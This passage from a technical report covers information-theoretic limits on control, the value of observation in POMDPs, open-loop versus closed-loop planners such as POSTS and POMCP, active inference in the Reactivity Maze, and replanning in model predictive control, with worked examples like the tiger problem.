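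1. Consider only the runs in which the controller takes a particular action $a$. The starting states in these runs have the distribution $P(x \mid a)$. A blind policy that always takes $a$ would give the same results from that distribution, so $H(X \mid A = a) - H(X' \mid A = a) \leq \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$.
2. This holds for every action, and therefore on average: $H(X \mid A) - H(X' \mid A) \leq \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$.
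3. Knowing the action cannot increase our average uncertainty about the result, so $H(X') \geq H(X' \mid A)$. It follows that $H(X \mid A) - H(X') \leq \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$.
4. Adding $I(X;A) = H(X) - H(X \mid A)$ to both sides gives the theorem.

The first step is why the blind term has to cover every starting distribution. An observation changes the distribution an action works on, and $P(x \mid a)$ may be very different from the original distribution.

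The bound is exact in Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, where a controller can flip a bit or leave it alone. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so the blind term is 0. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a controller that sees it can flip every 1 and always end with 0. One bit of information then removes one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the information and the entropy removed both fall to 0.53 bits.

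A controller can also waste information. Suppose the bit is already 0 nine times in ten, and the controller still follows every reading from that sensor. The bit ends at 0 nine times in ten, so the controller has removed no entropy, although its action carries 0.21 bits of information about the bit's initial state.

### A five-bit guessing game

A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

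A player who sees nothing should enter anything except 00000, for example 11111. The output is then 00000 if the computer picked 00000 or 11111, which lowers the entropy from 5 bits to about 4.94. A player who sees the first few bits can copy them and enter 1s for the rest. Each extra bit the player sees doubles the number of strings they can match.

| Bits seen | Output entropy | Entropy removed | Information the theorem lets us infer |
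|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last column subtracts the blind term, which is 1 bit in this game. A blind player removes only 0.06 bits when all strings are equally likely, but if the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, a player who always entered 11111 would remove a full bit. No blind player can remove more than that from any starting distribution, because one entry can merge only two strings into a single output.

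The limit of one bit per bit applies to the total, but individual observations can exceed it. The first bit the player sees lowers the output entropy by 0.09 bits, and the fifth by 2.83 bits.

The bound can seem to fail if we compare a sighted player with a blind one from the same starting distribution, as a harsher version of the game shows. After a wrong guess, the computer now outputs one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random. Suppose it picks between only two strings, with equal probability. A player who sees the string always matches it, which reduces the entropy from one bit to 0. The best blind player matches it half the time, and the output entropy is 3.48 bits. The two players' output entropies therefore differ by 3.48 bits, although the sighted player received only one bit of information. The theorem still holds because its blind term is 0, which a blind player achieves when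 the computer's string is certain in advance.

### Inferring information from performance

Agent foundations is a field that studies what agents are and how they work. Its researchers ask whether anything that reliably brings about an outcome must contain a model of its surroundings. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem gives a partial answer if we rearrange it:

$$I(X;A) \geq \Delta H - \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$$

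If a controller removes more entropy than any blind policy could from any initial distribution, its actions must carry information about the state. An observer can infer this without knowing how the controller works. A smaller reduction isn't enough to show this, because a blind policy might achieve it too. Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones both reduce noise, but only the headphones respond to the incoming sound.

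The inferred amount of information can be much too low. In the original guessing game, the estimate is only 1.17 bits for a player who sees four. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always matches them and removes all 4 bits of entropy, which implies at least 3 bits of information. An observer who also records the player's entries can skip the third step of the proof and use $H(X' \mid A)$ instead of $H(X')$. This raises the estimate for the original game from 1.17 bits to 3.06.

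Carrying information about the state is a much weaker property than having a world model. A wire from a sensor to a motor is enough to make an action depend on the state.

### Why entropy is a poor substitute for a goal

Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged in 2000 that control requires more than limiting entropy, although they considered the ability to limit it a prerequisite. A truck that never leaves London keeps the box's location certain but fails to deliver it. Some goals even require high entropy. A poker player, for instance, has to play unpredictably.

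Replacing entropy with expected reward in the theorem gives an inequality that is true but uninformative. Let $g(x,a)$ be the expected gain from taking action $a$ in state $x$. The expected gain of any policy is a weighted average of these numbers, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A blind policy achieves this largest gain if the system is certain to start in the right state, and the blind term allows any start. If the task is to open a safe, for example, the blind term covers the case where the combination is the one the agent always tries. No sighted policy can do better than that, so the inequality holds even without the information term.

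Entropy doesn't have this problem because it isn't a simple average over starting states. An even chance of two states has an entropy of 1 bit, even though each state has zero entropy when it is certain.

A more useful bound for rewards keeps the actual starting distribution. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (2022) compares a robot with an imaginary one whose observations have no connection to the state. The imaginary robot can do no better than the best open-loop robot, and mutual information limits how much the two robots' results can differ. For a one-step task that either succeeds or fails, let $p$ be the sighted policy's chance of success and $b$ the best blind policy's. If $p$ is at least $b$, this argument gives

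$$p \log_2 \frac{p}{b} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-b} \leq I(X;A)$$

A policy that always succeeds therefore needs at least $\log_2(1/b)$ bits. For a safe with 1,000 equally likely combinations and one attempt, this is 9.97 bits, exactly the information in the combination.

Weak observations can be surprisingly useful. If a blind policy succeeds half the time, 0.029 bits may be enough to raise the chance of success to 0.6, which is a fifth of the possible improvement. Raising it to 1 takes a full bit. No fixed rate converts bits into reward, because doubling the money in the safe doubles the value of knowing the same combination.

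Even the number of outcomes an agent can choose between may grow by far more than the information it observes. Suppose a channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender includes the correct 50-bit password. A sender who sees the password can convey the whole message, while one who has to guess it can convey only about a billionth of a bit on average.

### A version for goal distributions

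A 2026 extension of the theorem describes the goal as a probability distribution $G$ over outcomes $y$. In state $x$, a controller that produces outcomes with probabilities $P(y \mid x)$ has the loss

$$\sum_y G(y) \log_2 \frac{G(y)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The loss is zero if the outcomes match the goal distribution exactly, and large if the controller makes a desired outcome very unlikely. The overall loss is the average of this loss over the starting states.

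If a sighted controller has zero loss, its actions must carry at least as many bits of information about the state as the lowest loss of any blind controller. A blind controller can choose actions with the same overall frequencies as the sighted one. In each state, the divergence between the two controllers' outcomes is then at most the divergence between their actions. The divergence between their actions, averaged over states, is $I(X;A)$, so this blind controller's loss is at most $I(X;A)$, and the best blind controller's loss is no higher. If the sighted controller misses the goal slightly, the bound needs a correction term.

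Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella when it's rainy or without one when it's dry. An agent that sees the weather can always succeed. The best blind agent goes out and tosses a coin to decide about the umbrella, for a loss of 1 bit. To always succeed, the sighted agent's action must therefore carry at least 1 bit of information about the weather. The original theorem does not imply this, because a blind agent can stay at home and always fail, and an outcome that is certain has zero entropy even when it is a failure.

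This loss still differs from ordinary expected reward. An agent that always takes an umbrella succeeds half the time, as does the agent that tosses a coin, but the agent that always takes an umbrella has infinite loss because it never succeeds on a dry day.

The best blind loss is easier to calculate than the original blind term, which requires a search over all starting distributions. If every desired outcome is possible in every state, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the action probabilities converges to the best blind loss.

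### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, note that the Touchette-Lloyd model covers only one step and only entropy reduction. They study rewards over many steps, but they measure information about the transition probabilities instead of about the current state. They ask how much an observer who knows nothing about these probabilities learns about them from seeing which policy is best.

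With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step. Harwood and colleagues start with a uniform distribution over all possible sets of transition probabilities. Swapping the effects of two actions in one state turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties have probability zero. Learning the best policy narrows the possibilities to one of $m^n$ equal shares, so it provides

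$$\log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

For a problem the size of the London-to-Paris delivery, with six states and four actions, this is 12 bits. The result covers any non-constant reward that depends only on the state. It holds for discounted rewards, long-run averages and, with a minor condition on one-step problems, finite horizons.

These bits don't measure the value of observing the state during a run. A designer could learn the transition probabilities beforehand, and even the best blind action in a one-step problem reveals $\log_2 m$ bits about them. The finite-horizon result also doesn't cover policies that depend on the date, such as working for four days and quitting on the fifth. Harwood and colleagues leave policies with randomness or memory, partial observation and nearly optimal policies for future work.

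### Repeated control

Over many steps, an agent may observe the same fact more than once. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, count only new information. In this report's notation, the entropy reduction due to information over $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} I(X_t; A_t \mid A_0, \dots, A_{t-1})$$

Each term is the information that an action carries about the current state beyond what the earlier actions revealed. If the state is drawn uniformly from $k$ possibilities and then stays fixed, the first action that matches it reveals $\log_2 k$ bits, and later matching actions add nothing. Their earlier paper, *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008), shows that correlated measurements can't reduce entropy more than the same number of independent measurements can.

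This sum doesn't measure how much better a policy is than the best fixed plan. Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, calls an existing multi-step version of the Touchette-Lloyd theorem "very weak" because it guarantees only that some policy satisfies the bound. Bania proves that a policy can reduce expected cost below that of the best fixed plan by at most $\rho(I)$, where $I$ is the mutual information between all the states and all the actions, and $\rho$ is a function that never decreases, with $\rho(0) = 0$. This is almost true by definition, since $\rho(s)$ is the largest reduction any policy can achieve with at most $s$ bits. The bound shows that improving on the best fixed plan requires information, but not how much information a given improvement requires. Under stronger assumptions, the reduction is at most a problem-dependent constant times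 $I$.

More precise results are available for linear systems. Take the unstable machine whose error grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step before the correction and a new disturbance of variance 1. Suppose the disturbances are Gaussian and the controller wants to keep the expected squared error at $v$. If an observation leaves an uncertainty of variance $d$, the next squared error averages $1.44d + 1$, so $d$ must equal $(v-1)/1.44$. Reducing the variance from $v$ to $d$ takes $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(v/d)$ bits, so the controller needs

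$$\frac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{1.44\,v}{v - 1} \text{ bits per step}$$

Keeping $v$ at 10 takes 0.34 bits per step, keeping it at 2 takes 0.76, and keeping it at 1.01 takes 3.59. Reaching the ideal value of 1 would take unlimited information. The controller cannot keep the error bounded with less than $\log_2 1.2 \approx 0.26$ bits per step, but any rate above that is enough to prevent the exponential growth in error that occurs under a fixed plan.

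The data-rate theorem gives the minimum information rate needed to keep an unstable system under control. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit for systems held in a steady state. The information rate must at least match the rate at which entropy would start to rise if control stopped. For example, if a bit flips at random once a second on average, keeping it at 0 for 70% of the time takes at least 0.49 bits per second. The controller that needs the least information sometimes flips the bit the wrong way, because avoiding all such errors would require more information.

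*Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) bounds the number of bits a controller must receive to keep its average cost below a given level. The bound uses the information each action carries about the states so far, again excluding what earlier actions revealed.

Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, start from the costs of fixed plans instead. If $C(u)$ is the random total cost of plan $u$ and the sensor provides at most $I$ units of information over the whole run, the best policy's expected cost is at least

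$$\sup_{\beta > 0} \left\{ \inf_u \left( -\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta C(u)}\right] \right) - \frac{I}{\beta} \right\}$$

Information here is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). With no information, the bound equals the expected cost of the best fixed plan, and it falls as information increases. Pacelli and Theodorou tighten the bound using the fact that a good controller keeps the state near its target, which leaves less for the sensor to detect. In a linear test problem with moderate sensor noise, the tighter bound was over 80% of the true optimal cost.

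Sometimes the information isn't worth acquiring. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* studies systems in which the agent's actions affect how much it can observe. If measurements are noisy enough, even the best policy's total saving over open-loop control stays below a constant, no matter how long the system runs.

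## Planning when the state is only partly observed

A noisy sensor gives an agent only partial information about the state. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a doctor who doesn't know which disease a patient has. The doctor can wait, order tests or operate. Test results are evidence about the disease but rarely identify it with certainty, and the disease may get worse in the meantime.

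### The model and the belief update

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP with a set of possible observations and a probability $O(o \mid s', a)$ of observing $o$ after taking action $a$ and arriving in state $s'$. The agent sees $o$ but not $s'$, so it keeps a belief state $b$, in which $b(s)$ is the probability that it is in state $s$.

After each action the agent updates its belief in two steps. First it predicts where the action has taken it:

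$$\bar{b}(s') = \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Then it corrects the prediction with Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\, \bar{b}(s')}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}$$

The denominator is the total probability of observing $o$, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

A standard test problem has two states, one with a tiger behind the left door and one with the tiger behind the right door. In the version in pomdp_py, a programming library for POMDPs, opening the door without the tiger gives a reward of 10 and opening the other gives −100. Suppose that listening gives −1 and lets the agent hear the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, that waiting gives 0, and that the run ends when the agent opens a door.

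| Sounds so far | Chance that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| Left, left, left | 0.995 | 9.4 |
| Left, right | 0.5 | −45 |

For example, after two sounds from the left the chance is $0.85^2 / (0.85^2 + 0.15^2) \approx 0.970$.

Listening doesn't move the tiger, so only the correction step changes the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example that needs both steps. An agent is in a corridor of four squares, and the third square is the goal. Moving east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and an agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. At the start, the agent is equally likely to be in any of the other three squares. After one move east, the predicted probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. If the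 agent doesn't see the goal, it rules out the third square and rescales the others, which gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability that it is in the last square is 0.736.

The current belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to its future. Hauskrecht notes an exception for models in which observations or actions take effect with a delay. Otherwise, we can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs, and dynamic programming applies:

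$$V_t(b) = \max_a \left[ \sum_s b(s) R(s, a) + \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\, V_{t+1}(b_{a,o}) \right]$$

Here $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the average reward is the true expected reward because the beliefs come from a correct model, so the formula doesn't reward the agent just for believing that it is in a good state.

### From no observations to full observation

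If the agent observes nothing, the correction step has no effect and the next belief is always $\bar{b}$. In the corridor, a blind agent's belief after one move east is 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300, whatever the outcome of the move. Each action therefore changes the belief deterministically, even though its effect on the state is random.

An agent that receives no observations can work out in advance which beliefs it will hold and which actions the best policy will choose, so no policy can do better than the best fixed plan. Conformant planning is then a search for a path from the starting belief to one that assigns as much probability as possible to goal states. The strict version requires that probability to be 1.

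If each observation identifies the state, the belief always puts probability 1 on a single state. A rule that maps beliefs to actions is then an ordinary policy.

Between these two cases, the solution is a policy tree or a rule that maps beliefs to actions. With three decisions in the tiger problem, the best policy is to listen twice, open the opposite door if both sounds came from the same side, and otherwise wait. The policy tree has seven nodes, with separate branches for "left, right" and "right, left". Both histories lead to a belief of 0.5, so a belief-based rule needs only one entry for them. However, an agent following the tree does not need to calculate beliefs.

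| What the agent can perceive | Best behaviour with three decisions | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wait | 0 |
| Sounds that are right 85% of the time | Listen twice, then open a door if the sounds agree | 2.975 |
| The tiger's location | Open the other door | 10 |

The middle value is $0.7225 \times 10 - 0.0225 \times 100 - 2$, where $0.7225$ is the probability of two correct sounds and $0.0225$ is the probability of two wrong ones.

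With only two decisions, an agent that can hear also earns 0. It can listen once before choosing a door, but one sound is never enough to make opening a door worthwhile. An observation has value only if it can change what the agent does, so the first sound has value here only when combined with a second.

### Why ignoring observations never raises the optimal value

A policy tree can represent any fixed plan by having the same action at every node within a level. So, by the same argument as in the fully observed case, the best tree is worth at least as much as the best plan.

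A second proof shows where the gain comes from. Let $V^{\text{open}}_t(b)$ be the value of the best fixed plan from step $t$ onwards, starting from belief $b$. Suppose an observation changes the predicted belief $\bar{b}$ to $b_o$ with probability $\Pr(o)$. The possible new beliefs average out to the old one:

$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\, b_o(s) = \bar{b}(s)$$

If the agent keeps the plan that was best for $\bar{b}$, its average reward is therefore the same as without the observation. Choosing the best plan for each $b_o$ can only improve on this, so

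$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\, V^{\text{open}}_{t+1}(b_o) \;\geq\; V^{\text{open}}_{t+1}(\bar{b})$$

Now work backwards. After the last action, the open-loop and closed-loop values are equal. If $V_{t+1}$ is at least $V^{\text{open}}_{t+1}$ for every belief, then

$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\, V_{t+1}(b_o) \;\geq\; \sum_o \Pr(o)\, V^{\text{open}}_{t+1}(b_o) \;\geq\; V^{\text{open}}_{t+1}(\bar{b})$$

If we add the immediate reward to each side and then maximize each side over actions, we get $V_t(b) \geq V^{\text{open}}_t(b)$. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) proves the same result for infinite-horizon discounted problems.

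An agent following the best policy still listens only when the expected benefit exceeds the reward lost by listening. An agent that listens once and then has no decisions left loses 1 unit of reward and gains nothing.

### Blind plans as lower bounds

The best policy for a POMDP is often too hard to compute, so planners use bounds on its value. Hauskrecht points out that the value of any fixed way of choosing actions is a lower bound, because nothing can do better than the best policy. For example, a finite-state controller has a limited number of memory states, each with an action and a rule for choosing the next memory state after each observation. A fixed plan of $T$ steps is a controller with $T$ memory states that moves to the next one regardless of the observation.

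*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* uses an even simpler controller as a bound. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes blind policies that repeat one action forever. The value of repeating action $a$ from state $s$ satisfies

$$\alpha_a(s) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \alpha_a(s')$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bound for a belief $b$ is the largest average $\sum_s b(s)\, \alpha_a(s)$ over all actions. It is quick to compute but usually loose. In the five-step delivery, no single action repeated five times gets the box from London to Paris, so this bound is 0, while the best fixed plan succeeds with probability 0.9801.

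A planner can compute an upper bound by assuming that the agent will see the state. In the tiger problem with three decisions, the best fixed plan gives a lower bound of 0 and full observation gives an upper bound of 10. A planner can use bounds to rule out actions before computing the exact values. For example, it can discard opening a door without listening, which is worth −45.

But a planner shouldn't treat the upper bound as the true value when it chooses an action. A common shortcut called QMDP assumes that the agent will see the state from the next step on. Under this assumption, waiting is worth 10 in the tiger problem, because the agent will soon know which door to open, while listening is worth only 9. The agent therefore waits, learns nothing, and makes the same choice at the next step. Wei notes that agents using this shortcut don't take actions to gather information.

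Wei also bounds how much a single observation can add if the agent follows a fixed plan afterwards:

$$0 \;\leq\; \sum_o \Pr(o)\, V^{\text{open}}(b_o) - V^{\text{open}}(\bar{b}) \;\leq\; \frac{R_{\max}}{1 - \gamma} \sqrt{2\, I}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward or cost, and $I$ is the information in nats that the observation gives about the state. If only one decision remains, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ disappears. The first sound in the tiger problem gives 0.27 nats, so the bound is $100 \times \sqrt{0.54} \approx 74$, although the sound's true value with one decision left is 0. The bound does guarantee that an observation's value approaches 0 as $I$ approaches 0.

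In practice, an agent may observe and update its belief at every step but still choose each action as if no more observations were coming. Wei shows that such an agent loses at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \bar{I}$$

compared with the best policy. $\bar{I}$ is the average information per step under the best policy, and $\epsilon$ measures how bad the best policy's actions look to the open-loop planner. $C$ limits how much more often the agent encounters any combination of belief and action than the best policy does. Since $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as a planning horizon, the information term grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

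This second bound assumes that every action is expected to provide at least 2 nats of information. This requires at least eight different observations, so the bound doesn't cover the tiger problem. Wei describes the assumption as conservative and notes that in many practical problems the value of information falls to zero within a few steps.

### Open-loop tree search

Planners for large POMDPs usually rely on simulation. POMCP, a planner by Silver and Veness, starts each simulated run from a state drawn from the current belief. It builds a search tree with a branch for every action and every observation, and each node stores the average reward of the runs that passed through it. When the simulations end, the agent takes the action with the highest average, receives an observation and plans again.

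*Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning in Large POMDPs using Thompson Sampling* (Phan, Friedrich and colleagues, 2019) studies planners that merge all the observation branches after the same sequence of actions. This makes the tree much smaller. With four actions and 1,024 possible observations, two steps can produce almost 17 million histories but only 16 action sequences.

Their own planner, POSTS, doesn't use a tree. It keeps one set of statistics for each future step, recording how well each action has done at that step, so a horizon of 100 needs only 100 sets. To pick an action, it draws a plausible value for each one from the current statistics and takes the action with the highest draw. It therefore still tries actions that it has little data on.

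Merging the branches generally prevents an open-loop planner from finding the best policy, even with unlimited simulations. In the example with actions B and C, C leads to state X or Y, and the agent has to go left from one and right from the other. The merged node after C has a single average for left and a single average for right. Both approach 0.5, so the planner values C at 0.5 and starts with B, which succeeds three times in four. POMCP has separate nodes for X and Y, so its estimate for C approaches 1.

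The tiger problem is worse for these planners. After "listen, listen", the merged node averages over all the sounds the agent might have heard, so opening a door is still worth −45. Listening therefore appears to lose 1 point for no benefit, and an open-loop planner with accurate estimates waits at every step.

Merging has an advantage, however, when there are few simulations. A closed-loop tree spreads them over many nodes, and an average over two or three simulations is unreliable. An open-loop planner merges these nodes, so each average includes more simulations and is more precise, although it estimates the wrong quantity.

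Phan and colleagues compared the planners on three kinds of problem. In RockSample, an agent on a grid has to collect good rocks and avoid bad ones, using a sensor that gets less reliable with distance. In Battleship, the agent has to find five hidden ships. PocMan is a version of Pac-Man in which the player can perceive only nearby or visible ghosts. The table describes the larger of the two RockSample grids.

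| Problem | States | Actions | Observations | Best with little memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample | 7,372,800 | 20 | 3 | POSTS, below 1,000 nodes |
| Battleship | About $10^{12}$ | 100 | 2 | POSTS, below 1,000 nodes |
| PocMan | About $10^{56}$ | 4 | 1,024 | POMCP, above 100 nodes |

These experiments used a horizon of 100 and up to 4,096 simulations per decision. When memory was unlimited, POSTS performed about as well as POMCP in RockSample, and an open-loop tree planner slightly outperformed both in Battleship. In PocMan, POMCP clearly outperformed all the open-loop planners.

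POMCP succeeds in PocMan, although PocMan has by far the most observations and we might therefore expect merging to help most there. Phan and colleagues attribute this success to the small number of actions and to the ghosts' random movements, which the player has to react to. In RockSample and Battleship, actions have deterministic effects and the agent is unsure only about the hidden state.

The memory test also favours POSTS because planning stopped as soon as a planner had used up its memory, so a tree planner with a low limit ran fewer simulations, while POSTS could use all 4,096. The results are therefore evidence about how the planners compare when memory is small and planning stops once it is full. POMCP is also an approximation, so a planner that matches it may still be far from the best policy.

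Another weakness of POSTS is that it updates the statistics for all steps at once, even though the value of an action at one step depends on the actions before and after it, which keep changing during the search. Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2019) address this in *Adaptive Thompson Sampling Stacks for Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning* with a planner called SYMBOL, which starts adjusting a step only after all earlier steps have settled. SYMBOL made better use of extra simulations than POSTS and needed fewer sets of statistics, typically 20 to 30 in RockSample and fewer than 10 in Battleship. POMCP still performed best in PocMan, as expected if the open-loop planners do worse there because their plans cannot react to observations, rather than because they search poorly for plans.

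### Adding a reward for information

An open-loop planner places no value on listening because it doesn't foresee using what it hears. Active inference offers a possible remedy, which is to reward information directly. The standard version scores each fixed sequence of actions by its expected free energy, where lower is better:

$$G(a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\log \tilde{P}(o_t)\big] + I(s_t; o_t) \Big)$$

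The distribution $\tilde{P}$ gives higher probability to observations that the agent prefers, so its logarithm acts as a reward. The second term is the information that the observation at step $t$ gives about the state at that step.

The agent's behavior depends on how these terms are weighted. With the tiger problem's rewards unscaled, listening has a reward of -1 and provides 0.27 nats of information, so the agent never listens. If information counts ten times as much, the agent listens twice and opens a door if the sounds agree. If they disagree, it uses its last decision to listen again, although it can no longer act on what it hears. Its average reward is 2.72, compared with 2.975 for the best policy.

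Wei proves that adding the information term reduces the upper bound on the agent's loss by $(C+1)\,\bar{I}/(1-\gamma)$. The proof requires further assumptions, including that rewards are large enough to keep the agent from being distracted by information. Reducing the upper bound also doesn't prove that the actual loss is smaller.

In sophisticated inference, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2021, the agent plans by branching on possible future observations and choosing later actions separately on each branch. Wei points out that this kind of planning would already find the best policy if it used rewards alone. But sophisticated inference keeps the information term, so the agent may seek more information than it needs.

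### The Reactivity Maze

*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* tests the two ingredients separately in the Reactivity Maze, a small problem that extends an earlier one by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. Five locations form a ring, and the goal is chosen at random from two of them. The agent can visit a cue that reveals the goal, but when it leaves the cue, it lands at a random location on the ring.

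A knob with settings from 0 to 4 controls how reliable movement is. At 4, the agent always moves as many places around the ring as it chooses. At lower settings it may fall into a safe place that it cannot leave. Rewards come only at the end:

- 1 for being at the goal with the knob at 4
- −1 for being elsewhere on the ring with the knob at 4
- 0.33 for being in the safe place
- −0.33 for ending outside the safe place with the knob below 4

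With the knob at 4, an agent can visit the cue, see where it lands and then move to the goal for a guaranteed reward of 1. But a fixed sequence of "visit the cue, leave, move" reaches the goal only one time in five, because no single move is right for every landing place. Its expected reward is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, much worse than the reward at the safe place.

The experiment compared six methods over 100 episodes each. Every method looked three steps ahead and replanned after each action, for up to five actions. Four methods search for a probability distribution over future states and actions. In three of these, later actions can depend on the state and the goal.

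| Method | Rewards information | Later actions can depend on the state | Visited the cue | Reached the goal with the knob at 4 | Ended in the safe place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | No | Yes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Planning objective | No | Yes | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| Joint posterior with information term | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Same, with actions independent of states | Yes | No | 100% | 1% | 43% |
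| Standard expected free energy | Yes | No | 55% | 12% | 46% |
| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes | 100% | 95% | 0% |

The third and fourth methods give the clearest comparison because they have the same objective and optimizer. Making actions independent of states lowered the success rate from 98% to 1%, although the agent still visited the cue every time. The joint posterior succeeded in 98% of trials and sophisticated inference in 95%, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so this difference is too small to show that the joint posterior is better. Sophisticated inference uses tree search, while the joint posterior is optimized gradually, so tree search isn't necessary for good results here.

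The fourth agent fails even though it plans again after leaving the cue, when it knows both the goal and its own location, probably because of what it does at the cue. There it still compares fixed sequences, which look bad because it doesn't know where it will land. It may therefore turn the knob down to try for the safe place, which would explain why it ended there in 43% of episodes.

The agent using the planning objective failed in the opposite way. This objective allows later actions to depend on the state, but the agent never visited the cue and in effect guessed between the two possible goals. The paper concludes that an agent also needs a reason to seek information, which the information term supplies.

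A planner can seek information without an information term. The best policy in the tiger problem listens only because listening leads to higher rewards later. The formula used in the maze lets later actions depend on the goal whether or not the agent has visited the cue. The planner can therefore act as if the agent will know the goal anyway, much like the QMDP agent that waits for the tiger's location to become obvious. An information term compensates for this error by adding value to visiting the cue. If later actions can depend only on what the agent will have observed, maximizing expected reward is enough to send it to the cue and make it use what it learns there.

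## Replanning after every step and model predictive control

Engineers use the term model predictive control for a method in which an agent makes a fixed plan, carries out only the first action, then observes the new state and plans again. Replanning is one of the most successful ways to control a machine. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) lists robotics, process control, energy systems and autonomous driving among the uses of model predictive control. However, every agent in the Reactivity Maze planned again after each action, and some still did badly.

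Replanning can use a shrinking horizon, where every plan ends at the same final step, or a receding horizon, where every plan covers the same number of steps. A receding horizon suits tasks with no fixed end.

The agent behaves in a closed-loop way, but it makes each plan without accounting for what it will observe later. It can choose the action sequence with the best expected result, or it can solve a deterministic version of the problem that leaves out the randomness. According to *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* (Homburger, Messerer and colleagues, 2025), engineers often choose the deterministic version when they lack computing power or a model of the uncertainty. Solving this version at every step is called nominal model predictive control.

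### Why replanning cannot do worse than the original plan

If the model is correct and the agent always finds the best fixed plan for all the remaining steps, replanning after every step gives an expected reward at least as high as carrying out the first plan to the end. After each action, the agent can still follow the rest of its old plan, so it switches only to a plan that is at least as good from the state it has reached.

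To prove this, let $V^{\text{open}}_t(s)$ be the value of the best fixed plan from state $s$ at step $t$, and let $V^{\text{re}}_t(s)$ be the value of replanning from there. If $a$ is the first action of the best plan, then

$$V^{\text{open}}_t(s) \;\leq\; R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\text{open}}_{t+1}(s') \;\leq\; R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\text{re}}_{t+1}(s') \;=\; V^{\text{re}}_t(s)$$

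The first inequality holds because the rest of the old plan is only one of the plans available in $s'$. The second follows from assuming that the result holds for step $t+1$. No decisions remain at step $T$, so the two values are equal there, and the proof works backwards from that point. The same proof works with beliefs in place of states if the agent observes the state only partly.

In the five-step delivery, replanning raises the chance of success from 0.9801 to 0.9963, which matches the best policy's chance. In the two-move example, replanning earns 30 instead of 15 if the reward $c$ for going down first is below 15, because the best plan then starts with up. If $c$ is 20, the best plan starts with down, and replanning doesn't help.

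The guarantee can fail if the agent doesn't look ahead to the end. If the employee who can work for 1 a day or quit for 10 planned only one day ahead, they would quit on the first day and earn 10 instead of 14.

It can also fail for nominal plans. In the five-step delivery, a nominal planner predicts no loss from waiting for the first two steps. If it waits, it has no time left for retries, so the chance of success is only 0.81 even though the agent replans at every step.

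But ignoring uncertainty sometimes helps. In the two-move example with $c = 20$, a nominal planner that assumes going up leads to A expects to earn 30, so it goes up. It then observes where it landed, replans and earns 30. A planner that correctly calculates the value of every fixed plan goes down and earns 20. The nominal planner is wrong to treat its landing place as certain, but this does no harm because it observes where it landed before choosing its second move.

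### A problem that replanning does not fix

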